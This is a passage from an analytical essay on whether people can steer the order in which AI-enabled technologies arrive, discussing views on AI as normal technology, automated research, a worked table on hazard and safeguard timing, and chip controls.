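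Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explicitly reject technological determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), especially the idea that AI itself will determine its future. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because organisations adapt slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and a more resilient society.

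Their argument is mainly about how people use AI, so it conflicts less than it may seem with Barnett and colleagues' view of the order of invention. But it conflicts with the claim that competition will quickly force everyone to adopt full automation. If hospitals, courts and companies take decades to reorganise around AI, their rivals will not overtake them at once, and people will have longer to choose which forms of AI to adopt.

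### When AI does the research

Drago's argument about talent depends on skilled researchers being scarce. If AI can do research, laboratories can redirect effort by buying compute instead of persuading people to change careers. Automated research might then make the order of technologies easier to change. It might also make the order harder to change, because many technologies could arrive close together.

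*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought, makes the optimistic case that people have some control over when particular applications of AI arrive. It argues that even a small speed-up could matter if it meant a protective capability arrived before a dangerous one. To speed up a protective application, funders could prepare the data it needs, build the software around it, or give it more compute.

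Buying research effort in this way is already fairly practical. According to OpenAI's report, its median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of AI a day at list prices, or about 600,000 dollars over 250 working days. With 60 million dollars, a foundation could buy 100 researchers the same amount of AI for a year. It would still need to find the researchers, because today's agents leave many tasks unfinished.

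In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, forcing people to make many consequential decisions in quick succession. If history since 1933 had run ten times as fast, about 14 months would have passed between Szilard's idea of a chain reaction and Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had to follow within two and a half years.

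Not every step in protecting people would speed up equally. Take the earlier hazard and safeguard, which needed 100 and 150 units of research and each received 10 a year. Now suppose that after the research, people need two more years to put the safeguard in place, for example by building factories, and that AI cannot shorten this. The table compares research at the original speed with research ten times as fast:

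| Speed of research | Share of hazard's funding moved to safeguard | Hazard arrives (year) | Safeguard in place (year) | Years unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 10.0 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| Original | 40% | 16.7 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Ten times as fast | none | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ten times as fast | 40% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Ten times as fast | 70% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0 |

Faster research shortens the unprotected period if nobody intervenes, which is an argument in its favour. But to put the safeguard first, funders would then have to move about two-thirds of the hazard's funding instead of 40 per cent, and they would have months rather than years to notice the problem and agree on the change. They could do better by starting the slow part of the safeguard early, for instance by building general-purpose vaccine factories before anyone knows which vaccine they will make.

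How soon this matters depends on how quickly AI speeds up research, and the laboratories' reports differ. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. OpenAI's 46 per cent measures the share of tasks its agents finish, not how much faster its research goes. Its researchers still have to choose the tasks, check the results and do the rest.

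The benefits also vary by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Automated research may therefore change the order of progress without anyone intending it, by speeding up fields where a computer can check the result. Mathematics is already an example. Some protective work, such as proving that software has no flaws of a certain kind, should benefit too, but writing a treaty or persuading a government to enforce one probably will not.

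Automation would also give whoever owns the chips more influence over the order of technological progress. If laboratories can buy research effort by the hour, chip controls limit all research, including work on safeguards. American chips that a Chinese team used abroad to design vaccines would count towards the same 12 million units as chips used to train a rival to GPT-6.
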